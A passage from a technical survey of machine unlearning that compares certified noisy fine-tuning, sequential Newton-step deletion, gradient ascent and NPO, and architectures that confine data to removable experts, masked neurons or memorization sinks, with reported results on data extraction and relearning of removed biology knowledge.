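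The other response is noisy fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the old model further on the retain set, cuts every large gradient down to a fixed size, and adds noise at each step. After enough steps, it makes little difference whether the procedure started from the old model or from a retrained one. Some earlier methods of this kind required a figure for how quickly the gradient could change. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this effectively ruled out modern networks, for which that figure is hard to compute.

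*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) explains that the standard of comparison for a certificate from noisy fine-tuning is a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy procedure. The certificate therefore guarantees less than it may appear to, because it still holds if the noise ruins both models equally.

### Generating weights with a hypernetwork

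A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. In *Learning to Forget using Hypernetworks*, Lara Rangel, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) trained hypernetworks to generate digit classifiers that fail on chosen digits. They first trained small classifiers many times, leaving some digits under-represented in each run, and saved 3.7 million checkpoints with each one's loss on every digit. The hypernetwork then learned to turn random noise into working weights, given a target loss for each digit. To forget the digit 2, the operator sets a high target loss for 2 and a low one for the other digits. One version uses only these targets, while another also takes the current weights and predicts a change to them.

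The generated classifiers scored zero on the forgotten digits in all the reported tests, as did retrained classifiers. On the other digits, the version that starts from current weights came within about 1.5 percentage points of retraining. The version that uses only the targets scored 74% when the forgotten digit was 2, compared with 92% for retraining. These scores come from the best of the many classifiers the researchers generated.

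An operator could, in principle, choose partial forgetting by requesting a medium loss, but the generated classifiers followed the direction of the request better than its exact level, especially when the target loss was high.

The experiments were very small. The classifiers for all ten digits had seven hidden units, or about 5,600 weights, and the hypernetwork was far larger than the networks it produced. It could forget only whole classes, and never the digits 5 to 9. The most serious problem for deletion is that the hypernetwork learned from checkpoints that recognized the forgotten digits and can generate such a classifier again on request. Lara Rangel and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable for strict privacy requests.

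### When requests keep arriving

A correction that works once may fail after a hundred requests, because each correction starts from weights that already contain the errors of earlier ones. For the Newton step, Guo and colleagues proved that the worst-case leftover gradient grows in proportion to the number of deletions. Handling the requests in one batch is faster, but the worst case then grows with the square of their number, because the program computes the curvature only once.

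*Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) shows that subtracting logged updates in several rounds gives the same weights as subtracting them all at once. The order of removal therefore adds no error, but each batch removed still damages the model further.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning for Streaming Forgetting*, avoid building on earlier corrections by returning to the original model each time. Before any request arrives, their method, SAFE, saves the original weights, the average gradient of the training data at those weights, and some statistics about each class. For each request, the program then does the following:

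1. It removes the deleted records' gradients from the saved average.
2. It uses the class statistics to estimate how a retrained model would respond to all the records deleted so far.
3. It combines the two into a single direction and takes one step of fixed length from the original weights, with some added noise.

The developer no longer needs the retain set, but has to keep the original model and the deleted records, which step 2 reuses at every later request. Keeping them would be hard to reconcile with a request for complete erasure.

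Shen and colleagues tested 20 rounds of 400 deletions each. The table gives average accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs.

| Data | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, SAFE | TinyImageNet, retrained | TinyImageNet, SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining training data | 97.6 | 94.5 | 75.6 | 49.6 |
| Deleted data | 91.8 | 92.5 | 42.7 | 47.7 |
| New test data | 91.2 | 88.3 | 42.5 | 42.2 |

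A retrained model should do about equally well on deleted and new images, since it has seen neither. The SAFE models did 4 to 6 points better on the deleted images, which suggests that some of their influence remained. On TinyImageNet, the method also lost 26 points on the retained data. It took only 2.6 seconds per request on CIFAR-10 and had the best average rank among the five methods tested. Shen and colleagues also proved a limit on the total extra loss over the stream of requests without assuming convexity, but a low loss does not by itself show that the deleted data no longer influence the model.

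A November 2026 result for convex models is much more encouraging. In *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied a developer who deletes records one at a time, up to a fixed share of the dataset, and publishes a noisy model after each deletion. They proved that a few Newton steps per deletion keep the error small enough to certify the deletions. The number of steps depends on what the developer may store and on whether the guarantee covers each published model separately or the entire sequence, whose models an observer could compare.

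| What the developer may keep | Steps to certify each model | Steps to certify the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| An unpublished model without noise | 1 | 2 |
| Only the published, noisy model | 2 | 3 |

Errors do not accumulate because a Newton step that starts close to the minimum roughly squares the remaining error, which makes a small error much smaller. A noisy model starts further from the minimum, so it needs an extra step. Certifying the whole sequence requires noise that grows with the square root of the number of deletions, about 17 times more for 300 deletions, so the developer needs a more precise result before adding noise to keep the noise tolerable. Shang and colleagues also proved that, under their rules for noise and precision, these numbers cannot be lower in the worst case.

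One test of the two settings without a hidden model used logistic regression with 1,200 records and deleted 300 of them one after another. When the whole sequence was certified, the model's distance from the retrained weights at the start of the last deletion was on average about 3,300 times the method's limit. One Newton step reduced this to 139 times the limit, and the final result was 0.03 times the limit. In a separate test with less evenly spread data, 14 of 3,000 deletions needed further optimization after the third step. The proofs assume normally distributed features and a deletion order chosen independently of the data, so they do not cover adaptive requests or deep networks.

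Researchers also disagree about which model the result of a sequence of deletions should match. The usual standard is a model retrained without any of the data deleted so far. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) argues that guarantees measured this way can only weaken as requests accumulate, because a bound on one record's influence becomes looser for a group. It proposes a different reference model and tests the resulting method on handwriting data, deleting all of a user's records at once. Membership inference attacks confirmed the protection for unrelated requests, but not always for related requests that the developer had certified separately.

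### Gradient ascent and NPO on ordinary language models

Developers of ordinary language models usually have no saved updates or gradients, and the loss is far from convex. Post-hoc methods therefore train the finished model further with a new objective. One of them is gradient ascent, the reversed training step mentioned earlier.

The loss on a word is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives it, so the loss can rise without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The push on the word's score also gets stronger as forgetting proceeds, because it is proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.01 when the word's probability is 99% and 0.99 when it has dropped to 1%. Nothing makes the procedure stop once the model matches the retrained one, which would still assign fairly high probability to many sentences of a withdrawn newspaper article because they are ordinary English.

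Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. It multiplies each example's gradient by

$$\frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the current model gives the whole answer, $p_0$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls. The weight starts at 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 0.002 once each of 30 words in an answer has become ten times less likely. The developer needs the original model's probabilities for comparison, but nothing from before or during training.

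Both methods can damage knowledge outside the forget set, because the weights that produce a forgotten answer also help to produce other answers. To limit this, developers usually add ordinary training on some retained data. Xu and colleagues review tests of NPO on questions about fictitious authors, in which putting more emphasis on this training improved both forgetting and general performance up to a point, then made forgetting worse.

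The protection may not extend far beyond the retained examples the developer uses. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, then used gradient ascent to remove answers about certain people's employers. Performance on the retained questions used in the extra training never fell below 99%, but it fell by 25% on questions about people who were in neither the forget set nor the extra training. The models' ability to complete those people's biographies fell by only 10%, which suggests that gradient ascent mainly damaged their ability to answer questions.

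A model can lose that skill and still retain the facts. In the smallest model, scores on the targeted questions dropped below 20%, but the model could still complete many of the biographies that contained the answers. It could complete more of them when they had appeared ten times as often in training. Larger models lost more of the targeted answers but could still complete more of the biographies. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, showed similar patterns. With OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data, Krishnan and colleagues again found that rare facts were easier to remove than common ones.

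More recent methods do better on some tests. In a survey of research up to August 2026, Xu and colleagues describe ReGLU, which restricts weight changes to directions that matter little for the retained data. It lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity to 35%, where guessing would give 25%. The model kept at least 95% of its score on a general knowledge test.

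Rankings of these methods depend heavily on what the score includes. OpenUnlearning, a project that compares methods under matched conditions, ranked SimNPO above a method that scrambles the model's internal activations. The scrambling method suppressed memorized text more strongly but did more damage to general performance. Gradient ascent plus training on retained data also suppressed the text strongly. It scored poorly on privacy because the resulting model behaved differently from one trained only on the retained data, and leaving privacy out of the score reversed the ranking in its favour.

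## Putting chosen data in parts of the model that can be removed

Corrections for deletion requests are hard to calculate because ordinary training lets every record change every weight. Localization avoids this problem by limiting which parameters a body of data may change during training. If only a small, known part of the model has learned from a publisher's articles, the developer can delete that part. SISA is an extreme form of localization that trains a separate model on each shard. Newer designs confine the chosen data to one part of a single language model, so the rest can still learn from everything else.

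Most of these designs use the model's feedforward layers. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), with feedforward layers, which process each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feedforward layer consists of several networks called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process that token.

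Deleting one ordinary expert can't be expected to remove a subject such as law, because the experts and the router train together on all the data and don't divide the work cleanly by subject. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tested removing single experts that a model had selected for concepts such as religion or clock times. This did not reliably reduce performance on those concepts more than removing a comparison expert did. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports a more drastic test on OLMoE, an open model that uses eight experts per token. Removing seven of the eight at one early or middle layer raised the average loss by less than 0.083, though removing them at the last layer raised it by 0.43. Where experts can replace each other this easily, removing some of them is not a useful way to delete the influence of chosen data.

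DEMix, a design from 2021, assigns experts by label instead. Each domain has its own expert in every layer, and only that expert processes the domain's text. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that DEMix does badly when some domains have much less text than others, because each expert has to learn basic language from its own domain. The attention layers also learn from every domain, so deleting an expert does not remove everything the model learned from that domain.

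### FlexOlmo: experts trained by separate owners

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, dealt with both problems by giving every data owner the same finished model and freezing it. Their design, from the Allen Institute for AI, works as follows:

1. The developer trains a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text.
2. Each data owner builds a model with two experts, both copied from the public model's feedforward layers. One copy stays frozen, as do the attention layers. The other trains on 50 billion tokens of the owner's data.
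3. The owner also produces a router embedding, a list of numbers that describes the kind of text the expert should handle. It starts as the average of the embeddings that a standard text-embedding model gives to 1,000 of the owner's documents, and training then adjusts it together with the expert.
4. The developer places all the experts side by side and stacks their embeddings to form the router.

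Expert $i$ receives the score $r_i \cdot x$ for a token, where $x$ is the token's internal representation and $r_i$ is the expert's router embedding. This score doesn't depend on any other expert's embedding, so the developer can add or delete an expert and its embedding without retraining anything else.

Each expert is trained alongside the same frozen public expert, so experts that have never trained together still learn to fit the same model. In a version with four experts, this coordinated training raised the average score over 24 tasks from 38.8 to 46.7. The public model alone scored 36.9.

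The full FlexOlmo model has eight experts and 37 billion parameters, of which it uses 20 billion for each token. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. In a comparison using four experts, FlexOlmo, which keeps the owners' data apart, scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on pooled data scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

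When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, scores for writing news fell and scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed, but this is weak evidence of forgetting. The task was to continue an article from its first 32 tokens, and another language model graded the result for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency. The public model, which had never trained on the news set, scored 76.0, while the full model scored 80.7. A model could lose those few points and still know many of the facts in the articles, or it could keep its style and forget every fact.

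The researchers also tested how much closed data an outsider could extract while an expert was in place. They chose mathematics because its expert had been trained on its data three times and was more likely to have memorized some of it. For each of 10,000 documents, they gave the model the first 32 tokens and sampled ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 1.6% for the mathematics expert on its own and 0.7% for the combined model. Even the public model, which was not trained on the documents, had a rate of 0.1%, because some openings have only one likely continuation. A successful deletion should therefore bring the rate down to about 0.1% rather than zero. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the expert with differential privacy before sharing it.

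### What the removal guarantee covers

Shi and colleagues state that removing a module guarantees the complete removal of its data. There is a good argument for this in the basic version of FlexOlmo. The public model existed before a data owner joined and did not change afterwards, and the other owners trained their experts without access to that owner's data. Deleting the owner's expert and its router embedding therefore leaves the same model that the developer would have had if the owner had never taken part. This deletes a whole source exactly, without retraining. An owner who wants to withdraw only one document has to retrain the expert.

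The guarantee does not cover copies in the public data. Shi and colleagues used a classifier to separate the news set from the public text in a single web crawl. An article that the classifier missed, or a blog post that quotes a news article, would remain in the public text and could influence the public model. Removing their influence would mean retraining the public model and then every expert, since each expert started from the public model and trained alongside it.

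The guarantee is also weakened if the developer takes the optional last step of tuning the router, after combining the experts, on public text that resembles each owner's closed data. To find this text, Shi and colleagues trained a classifier for each owner on 250,000 closed and 250,000 public documents, then chose the public documents it rated most likely to be closed. The tuning adjusts all the router embeddings together. If the news owner later withdraws, the remaining embeddings will still have been tuned alongside the news expert, on examples that the closed articles helped to select.

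The possible leakage is small. With eight experts, the router has about a million numbers (8 embeddings of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers), and the tuning uses only public text, so it is hard to see how anyone could recover an article from it. But the deletion is not exact, because the remaining model differs from the one that would exist if the owner had never joined. The developer could make it exact by going back to the untuned embeddings and repeating the tuning without the withdrawn owner, which took 5 billion tokens in the original experiment. Skipping the tuning altogether would also make deletion exact, with a small drop in the average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

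### Subtracting an expert from a merged model

FlexOlmo requires data owners to agree on a frozen model before they train. But the makers of many existing specialized models changed all the weights, including the attention layers. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (Fanì and Ersoy, 2026) presents DUME, a method that combines such models without further training if they have the same architecture. DUME keeps the feedforward layers as separate experts and averages all the other weights. The router is a ridge regression that predicts which domain a token comes from.

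To remove one of $D$ models, the developer deletes its feedforward layers and takes its weights $\theta_d$ out of the average:

$$\bar\theta_{\text{new}}=\frac{D\,\bar\theta-\theta_d}{D-1}$$

If an attention weight is 2, 3, 4 and 7 in four models, the average is 4. Removing the last model gives (16 − 7)/3 = 3, the average of the other three. The developer also subtracts the domain's share from the router's stored sums, as in the earlier ridge example, and solves for the router again. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, DUME reached 92.7% of the separate experts' performance on their own domains, compared with 79.2% for averaging all the weights.

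Fanì and Ersoy say that this allows perfect unlearning when the merging is reversible, as simple averaging is. Subtraction alone is not quite enough for the router, because the remaining domains' sums come from features computed with the old averaged attention layers, which included the deleted model. To get an exact result, the developer has to recompute those sums with the new average. This needs little data. In one setting, a router computed from 20 labelled samples kept over 99% of the performance obtained with 820. Recomputing is unnecessary if all the makers trained only the feedforward layers and left the other weights at their shared starting values. Either way, the deletion covers only the specialized training, and any copy of the data in the common starting model remains.

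### Choosing which weights may learn

Whole experts suit data that arrive in large, clearly labelled collections. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to localize data anywhere in a network, down to single neurons. The network makes its prediction as usual, but a mask then controls which parts learn from the error. In its simplest form, the training step becomes

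$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\; m(z_t)\odot\nabla\ell(z_t;\theta_t)$$

where $m(z_t)$ contains a 1 for every weight that the record $z_t$ may change and a 0 for every other weight, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

The researchers tested this on a model with 28 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about a fifth of the data. They added neurons to some layers and directed learning from these stories towards those neurons. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model to repair the damage.

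The main comparison was with data filtering, which leaves the forget set out of training. If the labels are complete, filtering produces the retrained model itself. When some forest stories were unlabeled, filtering let them into the training data, and gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering did. But gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

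DEMix failed this test whenever labels were missing. Deleting its forest expert improved predictions on forest stories because the other expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories.

A larger test used a model with 700 million parameters and directed learning on 20 virology words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising its loss by 1.69 on biology papers and 1.94 on ordinary web text. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on web text and retrained it on two biology documents. Afterward, its loss was still 0.18 higher than the original model's on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text, which suggests that some virology knowledge had been localized in the deleted neurons.

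*Selective Gradient Masking*, a refinement from December 2025, reduces this kind of damage. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a few attention heads and feedforward neurons in every layer for the forget set. They sort the training text into three classes by how sure a classifier is about whether it belongs in the forget set.

| Training text | Parts used for the prediction | Parts that may learn |
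|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget set | Whole model | Removable part only |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | Whole model | Whole model |
| Labelled as retain set | Everything except the removable part | Everything except the removable part |

After training, the developer sets the weights of the removable part to zero. The model is prepared for this because it trained without those weights on text labelled as part of the retain set. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda, recommends this kind of training but warns that it can backfire when labels are wrong. If a virology paper is mislabelled as retain, the model learns virology in the weights that the developer plans to keep.

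The 2024 version blocked gradients at the outputs of neurons, which also changed the gradients that reached earlier layers. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients normally, then set the unwanted ones to zero. In their tests, this gave better results on both the forget set and the retain set.

Even with perfect labels, masking does not give exact deletion. On unlabelled text, the whole model makes the prediction, including the removable part, so the gradients for the other weights depend on what the removable part has learned from the forget set. The forget set can therefore influence those weights through later updates on other text, even though it never changes them directly.

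### How unlabelled text ends up in the right place

Incomplete labels are normal in training data for language models. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Filtering with it would discard more than 8% of the training data. A stricter threshold would keep more harmless text but miss more hazardous documents.

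Gradient masking handles missing labels better because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues named absorption. Their proposed explanation is that labelled virology text first creates virology features in the removable part, and these features then help the whole model predict unlabelled virology papers. The other weights would then have less error to correct, so they would learn less virology.

Absorption would also explain why DEMix failed when labels were missing. The forest expert was inactive on unlabelled stories, so it couldn't help predict them.

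Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They measured the gradients that unlabelled text would produce, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text mostly updated the removable part, while English text mostly updated the rest. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so gradient size alone cannot explain how little Spanish those weights learned. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

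They also measured leakage by estimating how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to train on to match the masked model's Spanish after deletion. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7% of the unlabeled tokens. With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because every Spanish story that gets past the filter trains the model normally.

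Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish text had no label. Spanish is probably an easy case, though, because it has its own vocabulary and grammar, whereas a virology paper shares most of its language and much of its content with harmless medical writing.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

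In a more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget set was the 3.7% of the text in articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled as biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feedforward neurons for this biology text. They treated 90% of the other text as unlabelled and compared the result with two kinds of filtering. A weak filter left out only the biology articles, while a strict one also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

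At any given level of general performance, the masked model predicted biology text less well than either filtered model. It kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the strictly filtered model did. An ordinary model would have needed about 5 to 6% less training computation to match the masked model on general text.

Removing more knowledge than the filter does would help a developer who wants a model without dangerous biology, because a model can also learn biology from medical articles, which the weak filter lets through. But it would not be an advantage for a developer who has to delete a withdrawn article, because a model retrained without that article still keeps whatever it can learn from others.

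The researchers then tested relearning by fine-tuning each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the data.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU (post-hoc) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

RMU changes a finished model so that text from the forget set produces scrambled internal activations. The masked model needed seven times as much text as the RMU model to recover its knowledge of biology, which suggests that most of that knowledge had really been removed. Part of the masked model's small lead over the weakly filtered model may come from its slightly worse general performance. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training a weakly filtered model early to match the masked model's general performance, the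 two recovered in much the same way towards the end.

All these results measure how well the model predicts text. The models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. Neither masking nor filtering offers much protection if a user pastes the missing biology into a prompt.

### Several removable modules and larger models

Roland and colleagues applied the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds one small module per topic to every feedforward layer. In the main experiment, they trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language used as a proxy for specialized code.

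The compute ratio measures performance. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts a topic as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training on all the data. When all the data was labeled, deleting a module gave about the same result as filtering out its topic. When half the data had no labels, the ratio on deleted topics was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, where lower means better removal. But the labels were missing at random, and a real classifier would be more likely to miss unusual or disguised documents. In a blog post about the method, Roland and colleagues name such errors as a question for further work.

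Filtering needs a separate training run for every combination of topics, whereas a single GRAM model with four modules can be switched between all 16 combinations. The model worked well with all four modules on, although training had never activated more than one at a time. An operator can also weaken a topic without removing it, by multiplying its module's output by a number between 0 and 1. Performance on that topic rises gradually with the number, while general performance stays the same.

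However, GRAM is a less strict way to delete data than Selective Gradient Masking. To improve performance, it sometimes lets topic data change the shared weights, and it did so for half of the topic batches in the 800-million-parameter experiment. Those weights remain after the developer deletes the module. The comparison with filtering is therefore evidence about what the model can do, but it doesn't establish that the data left no trace.

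A simpler alternative that avoids this is to train a model on general text only, freeze it, and then train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each topic. Deleting an adapter leaves a model that never trained on the labelled topic data, much as in FlexOlmo. With complete labels, this matched filtering about as closely as GRAM did. But performance fell when several adapters were active together, and with half the labels missing, the method removed no more than filtering did (0.85). The adapter may be the better choice for withdrawn articles that the developer can identify. The case for GRAM is stronger when nobody can identify all the relevant text.

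Both methods gave results close to those of filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only one run at each of the two largest sizes. On deleted topics, the models fell further behind the ordinary model as size increased, but Roland and colleagues point out that larger models were still better at these topics than small ones in absolute terms. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, states in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. It also notes that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

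The number of modules is another limit. Roland and colleagues tested up to 20 story topics in a small model, and removal became slightly weaker as the number of topics grew. Ghosal and colleagues' language model, NULLs, handles far more sources by using masks on shared neurons.

### Moving knowledge out of an existing model

All of these masking methods require training from scratch. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts after pretraining. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models:

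1. In every layer, the program finds the eight experts that hazardous text uses most in excess of general text. It adds copies of them to the model and scales down the originals.
2. Training continues with masks. Hazardous text may change only the new experts and general text only the original ones, while both may change the router. General text also has to manage without the new experts, and extra penalties steer hazardous text towards them.
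3. The developer deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to clean up what remains in the other weights.

The researchers kept the deleted experts so they could restore them for authorized users. They tested three open models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons. Random guessing scores 25% on this test. MMLU is a broad test of academic knowledge. All scores are percentages.

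| Model | WMDP-Bio, original | WMDP-Bio, new experts present | WMDP-Bio, new experts deleted | MMLU, original | MMLU, new experts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 74.3 | 68.7 |

The loss of 4 to 6 points on MMLU came mostly from biology and health subjects, which make up only 15% of its questions. Results for cybersecurity were similar, with smaller losses on MMLU, but Gemma 4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%.

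The first two steps removed less of the knowledge than the table suggests. After the new experts were deleted, but without the RMU clean-up, Qwen3.5 still scored 62.9% on WMDP-Bio, Intern-S2 64.3% and Gemma 4 70.2%. The new experts contained enough knowledge to answer the questions, but so did much of the original model. This is understandable, since the attention layers and other shared weights were frozen during the step meant to move the knowledge into the new experts.

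Jin and colleagues then tested whether the knowledge returned when they fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without the life-science material. They put the new experts back before fine-tuning, so that the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned, and deleted them again afterwards. Qwen3.5's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, Gemma 4's from 33.6% to 41.3% and Intern-S2's from 29.6% to 55.0%. With RMU alone, Qwen3.5's score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, nearly back to the original model's score.

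Only a developer who still has the deleted experts can use this procedure. Someone who downloads the public model has to fine-tune it without them. In a control experiment that did this, scores rose to 63.0% for Qwen3.5, 64.6% for Intern-S2 and 55.7% for Gemma 4. The first two scores are almost exactly what they were before RMU was applied. For those models, ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text had undone RMU's effect on the test, leaving only the effect of deleting the experts.

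## Switching off one source among millions in a shared model

Deletion is cleanest when each source has its own part of the model, but a developer with millions of sources can't give each one its own expert. A single newspaper article is far too short to teach an expert anything general. Thousands of articles use the same grammar and mention the same regulators, and a model learns these things best in weights trained on all of them. But the more weights the articles share, the harder it is to remove one article's influence. Two designs from the same researchers, Memorization Sinks and NULLs, try to avoid this trade-off. In both, some neurons learn from every source, and each source also trains a small set of extra neurons that few other sources use.

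### Why strict separation works badly

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first looked for memorized text in an ordinary model. They trained a language model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories that it saw once and 100 that it saw 128 times, often enough to learn them almost by heart. They used two existing methods to find the neurons responsible for the repeated stories. Switching these neurons off removed only part of the memorized text and made the model worse at predicting new stories. The damage was smaller when the repeated text contained strings of random tokens.

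This is probably because a model can recite an ordinary story with the same features it uses to write one, while a random string needs separate storage. For a simplified linear network, the researchers proved that training does not reach a cleanly separated solution even when one exists. Gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that fit the data, and slightly adjusting many existing features takes smaller weights than adding a new one.

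They then forced a separation with a method close to gradient routing. Training on the repeated stories updated only one group of neurons in each feedforward layer (the memorization neurons), and training on all other stories updated only the rest (the general neurons). Even before the researchers removed anything, this model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did, because its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the memorization neurons made its predictions worse still, and the damage increased as training went on.

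The damage arises because the two groups make their predictions together. Suppose a model adds the outputs of a general neuron and a memorization neuron, and the right answer for most text is 10. If the memorization neuron has learned to output 4, the general neuron only has to output 6. Deleting the memorization neuron leaves a prediction of 6, while a retrained model would predict 10. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation. Selective Gradient Masking reduces it by training partly without the removable part, and Memorization Sinks does something similar for a very large number of sources.

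### A shared backbone and a pool of sinks

The design changes only the feedforward layers:

1. The developer divides the neurons in each layer into a shared backbone and a pool of sinks.
2. Every source gets an identifier. A random number generator that starts from this identifier picks the source's sinks. This selection, called a mask, is the same every time, so the program can recreate it instead of storing it.
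3. While the model trains on a source, the backbone and that source's sinks are active. All other sinks output zero and do not learn.
4. To forget the source, the operator stops activating its sinks.

In the 2025 experiments, the researchers wanted to stop a model from reciting repeated text, so they switched off all the sinks after training. NULLs, from June 2026, switches off only the sinks of a deleted source. It keeps the rest in use because they contain much of what the model knows about particular sources.

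The main NULLs model has a billion parameters and treats each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. It has 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and activates 100 of the sinks for each article. Each sink therefore serves about 75,000 articles, and only the combination of 100 is specific to one article. If the program picks the sinks at random, two articles have on average

$$100\times\frac{100}{8000}=1.25$$

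sinks in common, and about 28% of pairs have none.

### Why an article's own facts settle in its sinks

The backbone and the active sinks both learn from every article, but they forget at different rates. This difference separates shared facts from specific ones, even though nothing in the training procedure labels them.

Training on one text slightly weakens what the model has learned from others. The backbone changes at every step, so it gradually loses a detail that appears in only one article, such as a whistleblower's name. The article's sinks keep the detail much longer because they change only when training reaches a text that uses them. Once the sinks can predict the detail, the backbone also has less error to learn from. A regulator's fine that many newspapers covered stays in the backbone because training on other articles keeps reinforcing it.

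Ghosal and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified single layer. Suppose that a text appears $k$ times in $N$ training steps. Each appearance strengthens a detail by $a$, and each of the other steps weakens it by $b$ in the neurons that it changes. Leaving out some constants, the strength at the end is

$$\text{backbone: } ka-(N-k)\,b,\qquad \text{sinks: } ka-\rho\,(N-k)\,b$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the other steps that use the text's sinks. With 10 appearances in 1,000 steps, $a=1$ and $b=0.01$, the backbone keeps 0.1 of the original 10. If other texts use each sink 1.25% of the time, as in NULLs, the sinks keep about 9.9. If they use it 30% of the time, the sinks keep about 7.

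The experiments show a similar pattern. The researchers trained a model on the same story once every 40 steps and tracked its loss on that story. In ordinary training, the loss kept rising and falling as the model forgot and relearned the story. With sinks, the swings were smaller and the loss stayed lower. In the experiment that repeated 100 stories, the backbone also memorized some of the text at first but lost part of it later in training. An article that appears only near the end of training may therefore leave more in the backbone, because it has less time to fade.

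*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) gives a similar explanation for a model with several levels of memory parameters. The fourth-level parameters are active 65,536 times less often than the main model's. They receive fewer updates, from more similar texts, which protects rare facts from being overwritten.

### What the first version removed

In the children's story experiment, the model with its sinks switched off predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data. It did better than a model that never saw the repeated stories, so the backbone had learned something general from them. Switching off the sinks raised its loss on the 100 repeated stories from almost zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them, so the sinks held much of the memorized text but not all of it.

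Results on larger models were similar. Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens of general text mixed with repeated copies of 5,000 children's stories. Ordinary training left a large gap between the loss on these stories and on new ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of this gap.

Memorization Sinks relies on a text activating the same sinks each time it appears. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identifier, but it isolated the text much less well at 50%. Activating 70% of the sinks for each text also made isolation worse, because each sink then learned from too many other texts.

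In the larger experiments, each document's identifier was a hash, a number computed from its exact tokens. Exact copies therefore share the same sinks, but a lightly edited copy gets a different number and so different sinks. Text that appears in both versions would then tend to be stored in the backbone, like any other shared fact. That is the right outcome if one version stays in the retain set, but a problem if the developer has to delete both. The developer could avoid this by finding near-copies before training and giving them the same identifier.

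### Measuring knowledge with the truth ratio

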